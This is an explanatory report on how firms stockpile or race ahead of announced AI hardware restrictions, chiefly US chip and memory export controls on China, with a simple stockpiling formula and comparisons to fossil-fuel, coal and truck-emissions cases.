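# Stockpiling and racing ahead of announced AI restrictions

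## How a restriction can act before it takes effect

On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on selling China high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips require, and gave exporters until 31 December to comply. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone shipped about seven million stacks of it in the month between those dates, according to The Decoder's article *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

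A rush of this sort is an anticipatory response, meaning a change in behaviour caused by expecting a restriction that does not yet bind. People may expect it because a government has announced it, someone has leaked it, or they have guessed. A restriction becomes legally binding on its effective date, and the notice period is the time between people learning of the restriction, officially or not, and that date. Restrictions on AI can apply to the hardware developers buy, the products they release, or the speed at which they train new models, and in each case those affected may use the notice period to do what the rule will limit. The case that has recurred most often is the US controls on chip sales to China, which officials have revised almost every year since 2022, giving buyers several chances to learn to recognise the signs of a coming rule.

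### Chips, memory and machines

Developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute, which is the computing capacity used to train and run models. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time and the work of building them, needs a great deal of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the input governments can most easily restrict. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but hardware is physical, so sellers can withhold it and officials can count it, and a handful of firms dominate the main steps in making it. Because hardware is physical, buyers can also stockpile it.

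An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or H20, is a processor built for training and running AI models. It performs calculations faster than ordinary memory can supply data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Without HBM, an expensive processor spends much of its time idle, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. HBM now makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world market.

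Finished Nvidia AI chips come with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM stacks sold separately matter to firms that make their own AI chips, above all Huawei, which designs the Ascend line and relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to produce the processors. The research group Epoch AI considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

Making processors and memory takes specialised machines. Some print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light, and others etch the wafers or lay down thin films. Makers of HBM also need equipment to run electrical connections vertically through the stacked chips. Most of the leading suppliers of these machines are American, Dutch or Japanese, and they buy parts such as light sources from specialists. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes US policy as working backwards along this chain, from chips to the tools that make them and then to the tools'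 components, although the first rule, in 2022, already covered some machines.

A product's place in the supply chain affects how useful a stockpile of it is. A stored AI chip can go straight into a data centre, but a stored memory stack helps only a firm that can also get processors to pair with it. A chipmaking machine that arrives before the deadline can keep making chips for years, provided its owner can still find spare parts and people to service it.

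### Export controls and the path of a rule

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. The American system is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It keeps a list of controlled items and a separate Entity List of foreign companies and people who face extra licence requirements.

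BIS reviews applications to sell the most advanced chips and memory to China under a "presumption of denial", which the applicant has to overcome with evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers consider this close to a ban. The controls also reach some goods made abroad with American technology. Samsung and SK Hynix use American machines, which gives BIS legal grounds to restrict what they ship from Korea.

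A rule takes months to write, and many people expect it before it is published. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces how the first one was developed. BIS began work in spring 2022. It took technical advice from other departments and consulted a committee that includes industry representatives. The White House budget office then reviewed the draft and sent it to six more departments. In September the National Security Advisor gave a speech on keeping as large a technological lead as possible, and BIS has since called that speech a preview of the rule. BIS released the text on 7 October, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed it on 13 October.

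An attentive outsider could therefore have learned something from the advisory committee, the speech or the release before formal publication. Press leaks can also reveal a rule early. In 2026, for instance, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described a rule that BIS had yet to release.

The controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) show that buyers can have much more notice than the official period gives them. According to CSIS, Reuters reported in late July 2024 that HBM was a likely target, and massive Chinese stockpiling was under way by early August. Counting from the Reuters report, buyers had five months' notice. CSIS also says that the Chinese memory maker CXMT reportedly began acquiring equipment to produce HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had named such equipment as a logical next target. The timing is weak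 evidence that CXMT was anticipating controls, because the company was also nearly tripling its output of ordinary memory between 2022 and 2024, by figures that CSIS quotes, and a firm growing that fast buys a lot of machines anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives 2 December as its effective date but sets a "compliance date" of 31 December for the memory provisions. The Federal Register published the rule on 5 December, and the public could comment until 31 January 2025. For a company deciding whether it could still ship HBM, only 31 December mattered, so this section treats it as the effective date.

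Sales can continue even after a rule takes effect. A savings clause allows named transactions already under way to finish, and BIS sometimes issues general licences that temporarily allow a controlled trade to continue. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says that slow rule-making may signal what is coming and, together with general licences, may allow Chinese firms to stockpile chips and machines.

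BIS has tried to give companies less warning. It told GAO that it issued the 2022 and 2023 rules as "interim final" rules, which it can enforce before the public comment period ends, partly to avoid stockpiling. Companies complained that this left them no time to understand the rules or point out unintended consequences. Interim final rules remove only the last part of the notice period, because companies can still learn of a restriction from speeches and leaks. Such rules can also include a grace period, as the December 2024 rule did when it gave memory exporters four weeks.

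Some of the main rounds since 2022 loosened the controls. The January 2025 entry, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The last entry is a rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, which BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

| Released or issued | Round |
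|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| 17 October 2023 | Revised chip and machine controls |
| 4 April 2024 | Corrections and clarifications |
| 2 December 2024 | Memory and further machine controls |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 |
| 13 May 2025 | Announced withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule |
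| August 2025 | Approval of H20 sales |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips |
| 15 November 2026 | Remote-access rule |

### Four ways to respond

The most familiar response is to stockpile an input. Huawei acquired several years' supply of critical American chips before the US tightened its Entity List controls in 2020, according to CSIS. Stockpiling works for inputs that can be stored. The yearly cost of holding a stockpile consists of the capital tied up in it, the storage, and the value it loses as better products appear, a loss that can be large for AI hardware.

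Some activities can't be stockpiled, so companies respond by doing them sooner. A company can release a model before a rule on releases applies, or start a large training run earlier than planned so that it finishes before a limit takes effect. The drawbacks come mostly from rushing, such as having less time for testing or using hardware that the developer would rather have replaced first.

A firm may also try to gain exempt status. Many rules exempt what already exists, temporarily or permanently, which lawyers call grandfathering. Such a rule needs a cut-off date to determine which purchases, products or projects are exempt, and this date can fall before the rule takes effect. A data centre that has customers before the cut-off may have rights that an identical one opening a week later lacks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes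 a mild version in the November 2026 rule, which gives data centres already providing significant compute to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. A generous exemption gives a firm reason to start a project it does not much want, just to hold exempt status.

The fourth response is to hold back rather than rush. A firm that expects a restriction may wait until it knows the terms, particularly before making an investment it could not undo. Some companies told GAO that they had stopped doing business with customers they thought BIS might be worried about. Some of that trade was presumably still legal, so the expectation of a rule was enough to reduce it.

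Nervous sellers can hold back while eager buyers in the same market rush to buy, so nobody can tell the direction of the overall effect from the announcement alone. Adjustments made after a restriction takes effect are a separate matter. Nvidia, for example, cut the speed of the links between its chips to produce the A800 and H800 for China in response to the October 2022 rule, which was already in effect.

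### Moved or added activity

A surge before a deadline can combine pull-forward, which is activity moved to an earlier date, with activity that would otherwise never have happened.

For example, a chipmaker uses 10,000 stacks of memory a month and learns that a ban will take effect in one month. It buys 40,000 stacks before the deadline. It would have bought 10,000 of them that month anyway. The other 30,000 are pull-forward, meaning they replace purchases it would have made over the following three months. In the year after the announcement, the firm would have bought 120,000 stacks with no ban and none under a ban that took effect immediately. With a month's notice it buys 40,000, so it can keep producing for four months instead of stopping immediately. The ban still removes two-thirds of the year's supply and everything after that.

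Suppose instead that fear of the ban leads the same firm to build a memory factory it would never otherwise have considered, and to fill it with machines during the notice period. These purchases don't replace later ones. If the factory succeeds, the firm may have more memory over the next decade than if nobody had proposed a ban.

Whether advance notice defeats a measure therefore depends on the distinction between pull-forward and added activity. Pull-forward delays the effect of a lasting restriction and can cancel the effect of a short one, since a six-month ban has little effect on a firm with six months' stock. Unlike pull-forward, added activity can leave a firm with more over the whole period than it would have had without the restriction, and a measure that provokes enough of it backfires even if everyone complies.

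Analysts can seldom separate the two from sales figures. When a government announces a tax increase, buyers rush to purchase before it takes effect, and sales then fall below their usual level. The size of that drop shows how many of the early purchases would otherwise have been made later. After a ban, legal sales fall to zero regardless of what buyers would have done, so the drop doesn't show this. An analyst has to estimate what ordinary demand would have been, which is hard in a market growing as quickly as the one for AI hardware.

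### The precautionary problem

Many proposed restrictions on AI are precautionary and meant to gain time, either to keep a lead over a rival or to let safety research catch up with what models can do. Announcing such a restriction may first lose some of that time by prompting stockpiling or racing before it takes effect.

Let *D* be the delay that a restriction would cause if it took effect without warning, and *S* the time that its targets gain by acting during the notice period. The net delay is *D* − *S*. If a six-month limit on training would set developers back six months, and they gain two by rushing beforehand, the net delay is four months. If the government lifts the limit after one month, the same rush leaves developers a month further ahead than they would have been with no limit. Even when the net delay is positive, the order of events can matter because the rush comes first. If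 a model arrives two months early, so do its risks, and the slower period afterwards does not undo that.

The worst case is a restriction that people believe will bind but never does, because *D* is then zero and any *S* is pure loss. The AI Diffusion Rule shows that this can happen. BIS issued it in January 2025, said in May that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. If anyone bought chips early because of the rule, the United States got no benefit to offset those purchases.

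A rule imposed without notice, however, can halt lawful trade while companies work out what it means, and its drafters lose the chance to hear about mistakes before they do damage. CSIS considers delay one of the greatest weaknesses in the American approach, but accepts that time to stockpile reduces the harm to US sellers as well as to their Chinese customers. How much notice a government can safely give depends on how large *S* is likely to be, which for hardware depends on how much a buyer is willing to pay to hold a stock.

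## How a buyer decides how much to stockpile

A buyer that expects a restriction must weigh the cost of holding hardware it does not yet need against the risk of paying much more for a substitute later. A short formula can use these to estimate how many months' supply to stockpile. The result is an illustration, not a forecast, because the inputs are rough and the formula omits pressures that real buyers face.

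### The break-even point

Suppose a chip costs *c* today, and the buyer will need it *s* years after the restriction's effective date. The restriction takes effect with probability *p*. If it does, a buyer without the chip must pay *v* for the best substitute, which could be rented capacity abroad, a smuggled chip, or enough slower domestic chips to do the same work. A chip in hand saves that expense, so it is worth *v*. If the restriction never comes, the buyer could have bought the chip later at the ordinary price, and having it early is worth only *c*. The expected worth of a chip in hand is therefore

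*pv* + (1 − *p*)*c* = *c*(1 + *p*(*v*/*c* − 1)).

The carrying cost, at a rate of *k* per year, works against early purchase. After *s* years of continuous compounding, a chip that cost *c* has cost the buyer *c* multiplied by e to the power *ks*. Buying early pays as long as this total stays below the expected worth. Setting the two equal and solving for *s* gives the most distant need worth covering:

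s* = ln(1 + *p*(*v*/*c* − 1)) / *k*

If the substitute costs twice as much as the chip (*v*/*c* = 2), the carrying cost is 0.4 and the restriction has a 50% chance of happening, then s* is ln(1.5)/0.4, or about one year. The buyer should stockpile enough for the next year and accept the risk of a restriction for later needs.

The expected length of the restriction also limits how much is worth stockpiling. A firm that expects a six-month ban has no reason to hold more than six months' supply, even if it is certain the ban is coming, because it can buy at the ordinary price again afterwards.

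### How much the notice period allows

A firm may want more chips than sellers can deliver in time. The most it can add to its stock is the number of chips sellers can deliver each month beyond its ordinary use, multiplied by the notice period in months. The table applies both limits to a firm that uses 50,000 chips a month and can obtain up to 100,000 extra, with *v*/*c* = 2 and *k* = 0.4.

| Probability of restriction | s* | Extra chips wanted | Extra chips bought with one month's notice | Extra chips bought with one year's notice |
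|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 years | 143,000 | 100,000 | 143,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 year | 608,000 | 100,000 | 608,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 years | 1,040,000 | 100,000 | 1,040,000 |

With one month's notice, supply limits the purchase in every row, so the firm gets two months' worth of extra chips whether it thinks the restriction is unlikely or certain. With a year's notice, it could obtain 1.2 million chips, more than it wants in any row, so it buys only as many as it wants.

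The formula behind the table starts counting the carrying cost on the effective date, as though the firm bought everything on the last day. A firm that needs months to collect its stock also pays to hold the early deliveries. At these rates of supply and use, including that cost cuts the amounts the firm wants to about two-thirds of those shown. A year's notice is still more than enough, and with a month's notice the two limits are nearly equal at the lowest probability.

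Delivery times further limit how much a firm can stockpile. If chips take three months to arrive, a firm with one month's notice can obtain only those that sellers already have in stock or in transit.

### Leaks and earlier rounds

Leaks, political speeches and experience of earlier rounds can all raise *p*. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story of 12 November, describes a response to little more than bad publicity. Chinese AI companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would add momentum to a US bill on remote access to chips. The House of Representatives had passed the bill in January, but the Senate had not yet taken it up. Some companies contacted data-centre operators outside China about reserving capacity, and traders inside China began stockpiling restricted chips.

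The story relies on three unnamed people and reports enquiries about capacity, not purchases. But the companies guessed correctly, as BIS issued its remote-access rule three days later. A correct guess gives buyers more reason to act on the next rumour, though they have less reason to do so after a threatened rule never arrives, as with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The price of a substitute

Better substitutes lower *v*, so the buyer stockpiles less. For Chinese firms, the main substitutes for banned Nvidia chips have been renting them in other countries and buying weaker models that the controls permit. Downing (2026) found in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that both were running short in early November. The remote-access rule then restricted overseas rental further (Associated Press, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026).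 Closing off one substitute gives buyers a reason to stockpile whatever they can still get.

Prices in China's grey market, where traders sell chips outside authorised channels, suggest how large *v* can become. *倒卖B300*, a report on the resale trade in the Chinese magazine Caijing, puts the US factory price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips at about $550,000. Dealers in Shenzhen quoted 5.5 to 7 million yuan for one in April 2026 and more than 17 million on 10 October. By late November the asking price had reached as much as $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

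With *v*/*c* at 5.5 and everything else unchanged, even a one-in-ten risk would justify buying 11 months ahead. This is a high-end estimate because it relies on asking prices for small lots in an illegal trade, which include a premium for legal risk. A large firm that can make do with domestic chips has a lower *v*.

The same chip can also gain value in one place and lose it in another. Thousands of B300s reportedly went up for resale after the remote-access rule (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). A plausible reason is that owners who had rented them to Chinese customers could no longer count on that business.

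### Obsolescence

Most of the carrying cost of AI chips usually comes from better chips becoming available. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the price of a fixed amount of performance falls by a third each year, which corresponds to a *k* of 0.4 before capital and storage costs.

Performance per dollar improved unevenly, though, rising about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. If capital and storage cost another 10% of the chips' value a year, a buyer with even odds of needing a substitute at twice the price would stockpile about two and a half years' supply in the slow period and six months' in the fast one. A restriction announced just before a new generation of chips should therefore lead to less stockpiling than the same restriction announced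 just after it.

Observers disagree about how quickly older chips lose value. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that they lose it faster than company accounts assume, because newer chips make better use of scarce electricity and few buyers have the power and cooling to run used ones. But rental prices in 2026 mostly held steady or rose. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers were renewing H100 rentals at the rates they had signed two to three years earlier. The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily reported in *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) that H100 rents had risen by nearly 60% in a year. By the end of November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A buyer planning a stockpile has to guess the carrying cost over the next year or two, and these prices show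 how easily the guess could be wrong.

A restriction can also slow obsolescence for the buyers it targets, because new chips make old stock less valuable only to buyers who can get them. In June 2026, five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chips tripled in price in China, reaching as much as $82,000 (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). If a buyer were certain of a ban and expected no improvement in the substitutes, the only costs of holding chips would be capital and storage. If those costs were 10% a year, it would be worth buying nearly seven years ahead.

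Few firms could finance the 608,000 extra chips in the table's middle row. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 or H200 at $26,000, so they would cost about $15.8 billion. A firm that could borrow only $5 billion could buy about 192,000, even if the formula gave a higher number. Warehouse space matters less for finished chips, which are small for their price, but installing them early takes power and data-centre space that the firm may not have.

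### Why a small risk can move large orders

A buyer who stockpiles for a restriction that never comes still owns useful chips and loses only the cost of holding them. In the table's first row, holding a chip for 0.24 years costs about 10% of its price. If the restriction comes, having that chip saves the buyer an amount equal to its full price, so a one-in-ten chance of the restriction is enough to cover the holding cost.

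Orders also change more sharply than stocks do. A firm that buys a modest reserve of three months' extra supply in one month nearly quadruples its order, from 50,000 chips to 193,000.

Even a small risk of restriction can lead buyers to stockpile, as US trade with China showed before China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each year the United States had to renew China's normal tariff treatment, or tariffs would have risen sharply. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) found that imports rose before each decision and fell after renewal, although the trade data implied a perceived risk of non-renewal of only about 3.2% a year. The swing in imports from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff change, so a threatened rise of 30 percentage points would go with a swing of about 19%.

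The formula predicts a larger effect. With a carrying cost of 0.25, which is more typical of ordinary goods, a 3.2% risk of a 30-point tariff justifies buying about two weeks ahead, which would raise one month's imports by nearly half. Some importers presumably chose not to stockpile, or dealt in goods that do not keep. Imports still rose, as the formula predicts, at an estimated risk far below the one in ten in the table.

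### Competition among buyers, and the seller's interest

A buyer who thinks a ban is unlikely may still fear that competitors will buy up the available chips, and that fear has the same effect as a higher *p*. Suppose the risk of a ban is 10%, and the chance of an equally long and costly shortage if no ban comes is 30%. The combined risk is 37%, and the firm in the example now wants more than nine months' supply instead of three. If enough firms stockpile for this reason, their buying will itself cause a shortage.

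Competition among buyers also raises today's price. Suppose every buyer resembles the firm in the example, a ban is as likely as not, and a month's notice leaves 100,000 extra chips available to each buyer. At the ordinary price, each wants 608,000. If the price of substitutes and the later price without a ban stay the same, today's price must rise by about 40% before each buyer wants only 100,000.

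Speculators add to the rush because they buy to resell, so their own needs do not limit how much they buy. Caijing found restaurant owners, gold dealers and beauty-salon owners trying to trade B300 servers in Shenzhen. One holder would sell a server from stock only to a buyer who also signed for eight future ones. Another reseller joined a crowd of 40 or 50 people outside a hotel and found that everyone he asked was also a middleman, so much of the apparent demand may have been the same few buyers counted several times.

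Sellers also gain from shipping early. They earn revenue that a ban would later block, and a rush of orders may let them charge more. The incentive is greatest for a product made for the restricted market, which few customers elsewhere want. It is weak when the seller could sell the same chip to someone else at the same price, as Nvidia often could during the recent shortages. Economists call fossil fuel owners' incentive to sell sooner the green paradox.

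### Comparison with inventory models of tariffs

Economists have studied stockpiling before tariffs in much more detail than stockpiling before technology bans. The same formula applies to tariffs, but because the product stays on sale, *v* can't exceed the price with the tariff added.

Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026), in *Tariff Front-Running*, matched shipping records to the accounts of 5,776 US importing firms to study the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. Firms' imports and inventories began to rise four quarters before a tariff, about when the government opened its investigation, and peaked just before the tariff took effect. For these firms, the notice period seems to have begun with the investigation. While they stockpiled, firms also began buying the same product from countries that the tariff did not cover.

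The paper then simulates firms that face uncertain demand and wait a quarter for each delivery, so they hold some inventory even when they expect no tariff. Storage costs them 20% a year and interest 4%, and they know the future path of tariffs exactly. They use up their extra stock over the three to four quarters after a tariff arrives. By the simple formula, a firm with the same carrying costs should buy 0.9 years' worth of stock before a 25% tariff (the rate on steel) that is certain to arrive, which is within that range. The match is partly luck, because the simulation covers a mix of tariffs and lets firms change suppliers.

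Khan and Khederlarian's *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?* examines tariff cuts under the North American Free Trade Agreement that were announced in advance. Firms postponed purchases and drew down their inventories until the cuts took effect. A buyer who expects the United States to loosen its chip controls has a similar reason to wait.

However, anticipation does not always show up in firms' behaviour. *How exporters neutralized an increase in tariffs* (2023) finds that Spanish firms eventually hit by US tariffs did not significantly change their behaviour between the first published list of products that might face tariffs and the final list. The formula, with Carreras-Valle and Lee's carrying costs, implies that even odds of a 25-point tariff should have led American importers to buy nearly half a year ahead. But the formula describes only what would be profitable,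 and firms may be slow, doubtful or unable to find a customer willing to hold the stock.

### What the formula leaves out

Sellers often ration chips instead of raising the price until demand falls. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Nvidia told customers that it could not guarantee to fill the orders, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). A buyer who expects to receive half of what it requests has a reason to request twice as much, so orders can overstate how much stock firms want.

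Governments can also overrule the buyer. About 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in early November 2026, according to another Reuters story, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). It is a coincidence that this number is so close to the stock in the table's middle row. Washington had approved sales to selected Chinese firms, and the firms wanted the chips, but Beijing was holding back large-scale imports to avoid relying on American technology. A government can also increase stockpiles by paying for reserves that no company would find profitable.

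The formula also treats chips as sitting idle until the firm needs them. A firm with spare data-centre capacity can earn income from its extra chips before then, which offsets part of the carrying cost. It should therefore buy further ahead than the table shows. A firm that a shortage could put out of business should also buy further ahead, because it will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a shortage.

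Finally, the example assumes the firm uses a steady 50,000 chips a month, but demand for AI computing has been growing fast. If the firm's needs doubled every year, the 608,000 chips meant to last a year would run out in about nine months, and the firm would need roughly 880,000 to cover the full year.

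## What announced restrictions did in other fields

Economists have studied how people behaved before restrictions on fuels, truck engines and land took effect, usually by comparing their behaviour with an estimate of what they would have done without the restriction. Truck buyers made purchases early to avoid a pollution standard, and some forest owners cut their trees before a protected bird could settle there. But most power plants with four years' notice of a cap on sulphur pollution bought no extra coal, and American firms facing uncertain climate policy invested less.

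### The green paradox

The most developed theory concerns fossil fuels. Most climate policies try to reduce demand, for example by taxing fuel or subsidising wind power. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, argued that this approach overlooks the owners of oil, gas and coal, who choose when to extract these fuels. Owners who expect policy to lower future prices have a reason to sell sooner, so a policy meant to cut emissions can raise them before it takes effect.

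In Sinn's model, an owner can extract a barrel of oil now and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. Suppose the barrel earns $50 today after extraction costs, and the interest rate is 4%. Waiting a year pays only if next year's profit will be more than $52. If owners expect a new policy to limit that profit to $51, they sell now, and their sales push down today's price until the profit is about $49 and waiting would earn them just as much. Consumers burn more oil because it is cheaper.

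The argument applies only if policy becomes stricter over time. A tax that takes the same share of profit every year doesn't change when owners sell their oil, because it reduces the profit from selling now and from selling later in the same proportion. A share that rises each year encourages them to sell earlier. A tax per barrel speeds up extraction if it rises faster than the owner's discount rate, and delays it if it rises more slowly. At a discount rate of 5%, the threshold for a $20 tax is an increase of $1 a year. Taxing carbon heavily from the start can therefore slow extraction, while promising to do so later may speed it up. Owners also extract faster if they fear that a future government will seize their wells, whatever its climate policy.

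*Too Much Oil* (Gerlagh 2010) distinguishes two versions of the green paradox. In the weak version, climate policy raises emissions in the near term. In the strong version, it raises the total damage from climate change over all years. A policy can produce the weak version and still do more good than harm. Gerlagh found that the strong version becomes less likely if extraction gets more expensive as deposits run down. If other energy sources are imperfect substitutes for fossil fuels, both versions may vanish.

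Policies with a long gap between announcement and start fit the theory best. In *Absolute abundance and relative scarcity*, Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf modelled an emissions quota with such a gap and found that emissions rise during it. The quota limits how much fuel people can burn while it applies, so fuel owners sell more at other times. The paper calls this the abundance effect. If some fuels pollute more than others, owners of the dirtiest have the most reason to sell early, because the quota will hurt their sales most.

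*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) gives a numerical example of how much an announced cap could raise fossil fuel use before it takes effect. In this simplest case, extraction is assumed to cost nothing, owners eventually sell everything, the interest rate is 3%, and a 1% price rise cuts demand by 0.59%. Without any policy, consumers burn 1.77% of the remaining stock each year. From 2050, a cap holds consumption 83% below its starting level. The cap displaces about 14% of the 2010 stock, and owners sell about three-quarters of that before 2050 instead. This raises consumption over those 40 years by about a fifth.

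In practice, resource owners have extraction costs, and their customers have contracts and machines of fixed size. Tests of the theory have found much smaller responses than it predicts.

### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

In November 1990 the United States adopted a law capping sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. The cap, known as the Acid Rain Program, applied to 263 of the dirtiest generating units from January 1995 and to most others from 2000. So mine owners had four years' notice that coal, especially high-sulphur coal, would become harder to sell.

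Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested whether coal became cheaper in those four years, whether the affected plants bought more of it, and whether they switched to dirtier grades. They used monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994.

Coal did become cheaper. On the spot market, where plants buy coal for prompt delivery without a long-term contract, prices in 1990–1992 were about 9% lower than in 1987–1989, after adjusting for quality, transport costs and other factors. The price discount for sulphur also grew by about 40%, as the theory predicts. However, these comparisons over time include no group of mines unaffected by the law, so something else may have lowered prices. By 1994, a year before the cap began, the adjusted price was above its 1987–1989 average. The authors suggest that a seven-month miners' strike in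 1993 explains the recovery.

The study has a better comparison for quantities. Older federal rules already limited sulphur emissions at many plants outside the first group, so cheaper coal gave those plants little chance to pollute more. The study compares the first group with these plants in the same states. Both groups had followed similar trends before the law passed, and afterwards the first group bought no more coal than the comparison group. Because the study counts coal delivered rather than coal burned, its figures would include any coal the plants stockpiled.

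Affected plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market did respond, increasing their purchases by 14–17% relative to the other affected plants. Most plants had contracts that lasted about ten years, so they could not easily take advantage of a temporary fall in the spot price.

The prediction about dirtier coal was wrong. From 1991, spot deliveries to the affected plants contained about 5–7% less sulphur than expected from the comparison group's trend. The plants seem to have been preparing to comply, perhaps by testing different fuels. The shift was larger in states where regulators had to approve each plant's compliance plan in advance.

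Di Maria and colleagues give several reasons why cheaper coal had so little effect. Most of the plants already ran almost continuously near full capacity, and nobody would enlarge an old plant for four years of cheap fuel. Most of the mines' customers therefore had no use for more coal, even if the mines were eager to sell early.

### Oil prices and the odds of a climate bill

The date a law passes is a poor one for measuring anticipation, because traders usually expect it beforehand. Norman and Schlenker instead used prices from Intrade, a prediction market. From May 2009 to December 2010, traders there could buy a contract that would pay $1 if the United States established a cap-and-trade system for emissions by the end of 2010, so a price of 40 cents implied a 40% chance. The price peaked at 57 cents when the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey climate bill, and fell to zero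 as the bill failed in the Senate.

The paper compares daily changes in this price with daily changes in oil futures, which are contracts to buy oil at a set price up to two years ahead. It found that raising the bill's chances from 0% to 100% would have lowered oil futures prices by 3.44%. The estimate was 7.08% for the 26 days when the odds moved by at least five percentage points. Small movements in a thinly traded betting market are partly noise, which may explain why the estimate from all days is lower.

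Several checks support the link. Prices of contracts for later delivery fell more, as expected if traders foresaw a lasting change rather than a brief glut. Oil inventories fell with prices, whereas a temporary glut usually fills storage tanks. Copper and aluminium prices, which also depend on economic growth, did not react significantly, so traders do not seem to have been responding to fears of a recession. Oil prices are also unlikely to have driven the odds, because politicians scheduled the decisive negotiations well in advance.

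Some economists doubt that betting markets measure beliefs well, so Norman and Schlenker also examined oil futures on two days of legal news. In December 2006, a key US Supreme Court justice appeared to favour states suing over carbon emissions, and in June 2015, a Dutch court unexpectedly ordered deeper emissions cuts. Oil futures fell on both days, although two days are a small sample.

Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by 2%. An earlier version of their paper gave a range of 2–4%. Nobody could observe this increase, because the bill never passed. A 3.44% fall in price would produce the same increase at the demand response used in their numerical example. The increase in that example is about ten times as large, but the example caps all consumption, while the bill would have covered only the United States.

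Two years of debate over a restriction that never came had a small effect. By one paper's calculation, the debate led the world to burn an extra 8 million tonnes of oil, roughly one day's consumption.

### Trucks bought before a new engine standard

In the fossil fuel cases, sellers have the main reason to hurry. Trucks are a closer parallel to AI chips because their buyers hurry. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised a standard that, from model year 2007, cut the nitrogen oxides new diesel engines could emit from 2.4 to 0.2 grams per unit of work, and soot by 90%. Trucks already on the road were exempt. The agency expected the standard to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on vehicles that could cost well over $100,000.

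Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, estimated the response from monthly US sales of the heaviest class of trucks between 1991 and 2015. They predicted each month's sales from oil prices, economic output, the year and the season, then compared the predictions with actual sales. Buyers bought several thousand more trucks than predicted in each of the months before the standard took effect, and fewer than predicted, by about the same number, in each of the months after. The net effect of anticipation on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so nearly all the extra early sales appear to be purchases that buyers would otherwise have made later.

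The method's prediction gives each calendar year its own baseline, so it would miss any part of the rush that buyers spread evenly across 2006. According to Smith and Lockridge (2007), in *2007 Truck Market*, analysts at the time put the total rush at around 55,000 trucks. Moving that many purchases from 2007 to 2006 would create a gap of 110,000 between the two years. Work Truck's *New Emissions Rules Promise Disruption in Truck Sales* quoted a forecast that North American production would fall from 358,000 to 207,000, a drop of 151,000, so the rush could account for nearly three-quarters of the drop.

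An earlier engine standard produced a similar rush. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that US and Canadian production of heavy trucks rose by 20–23% in the six months before the standard took effect.

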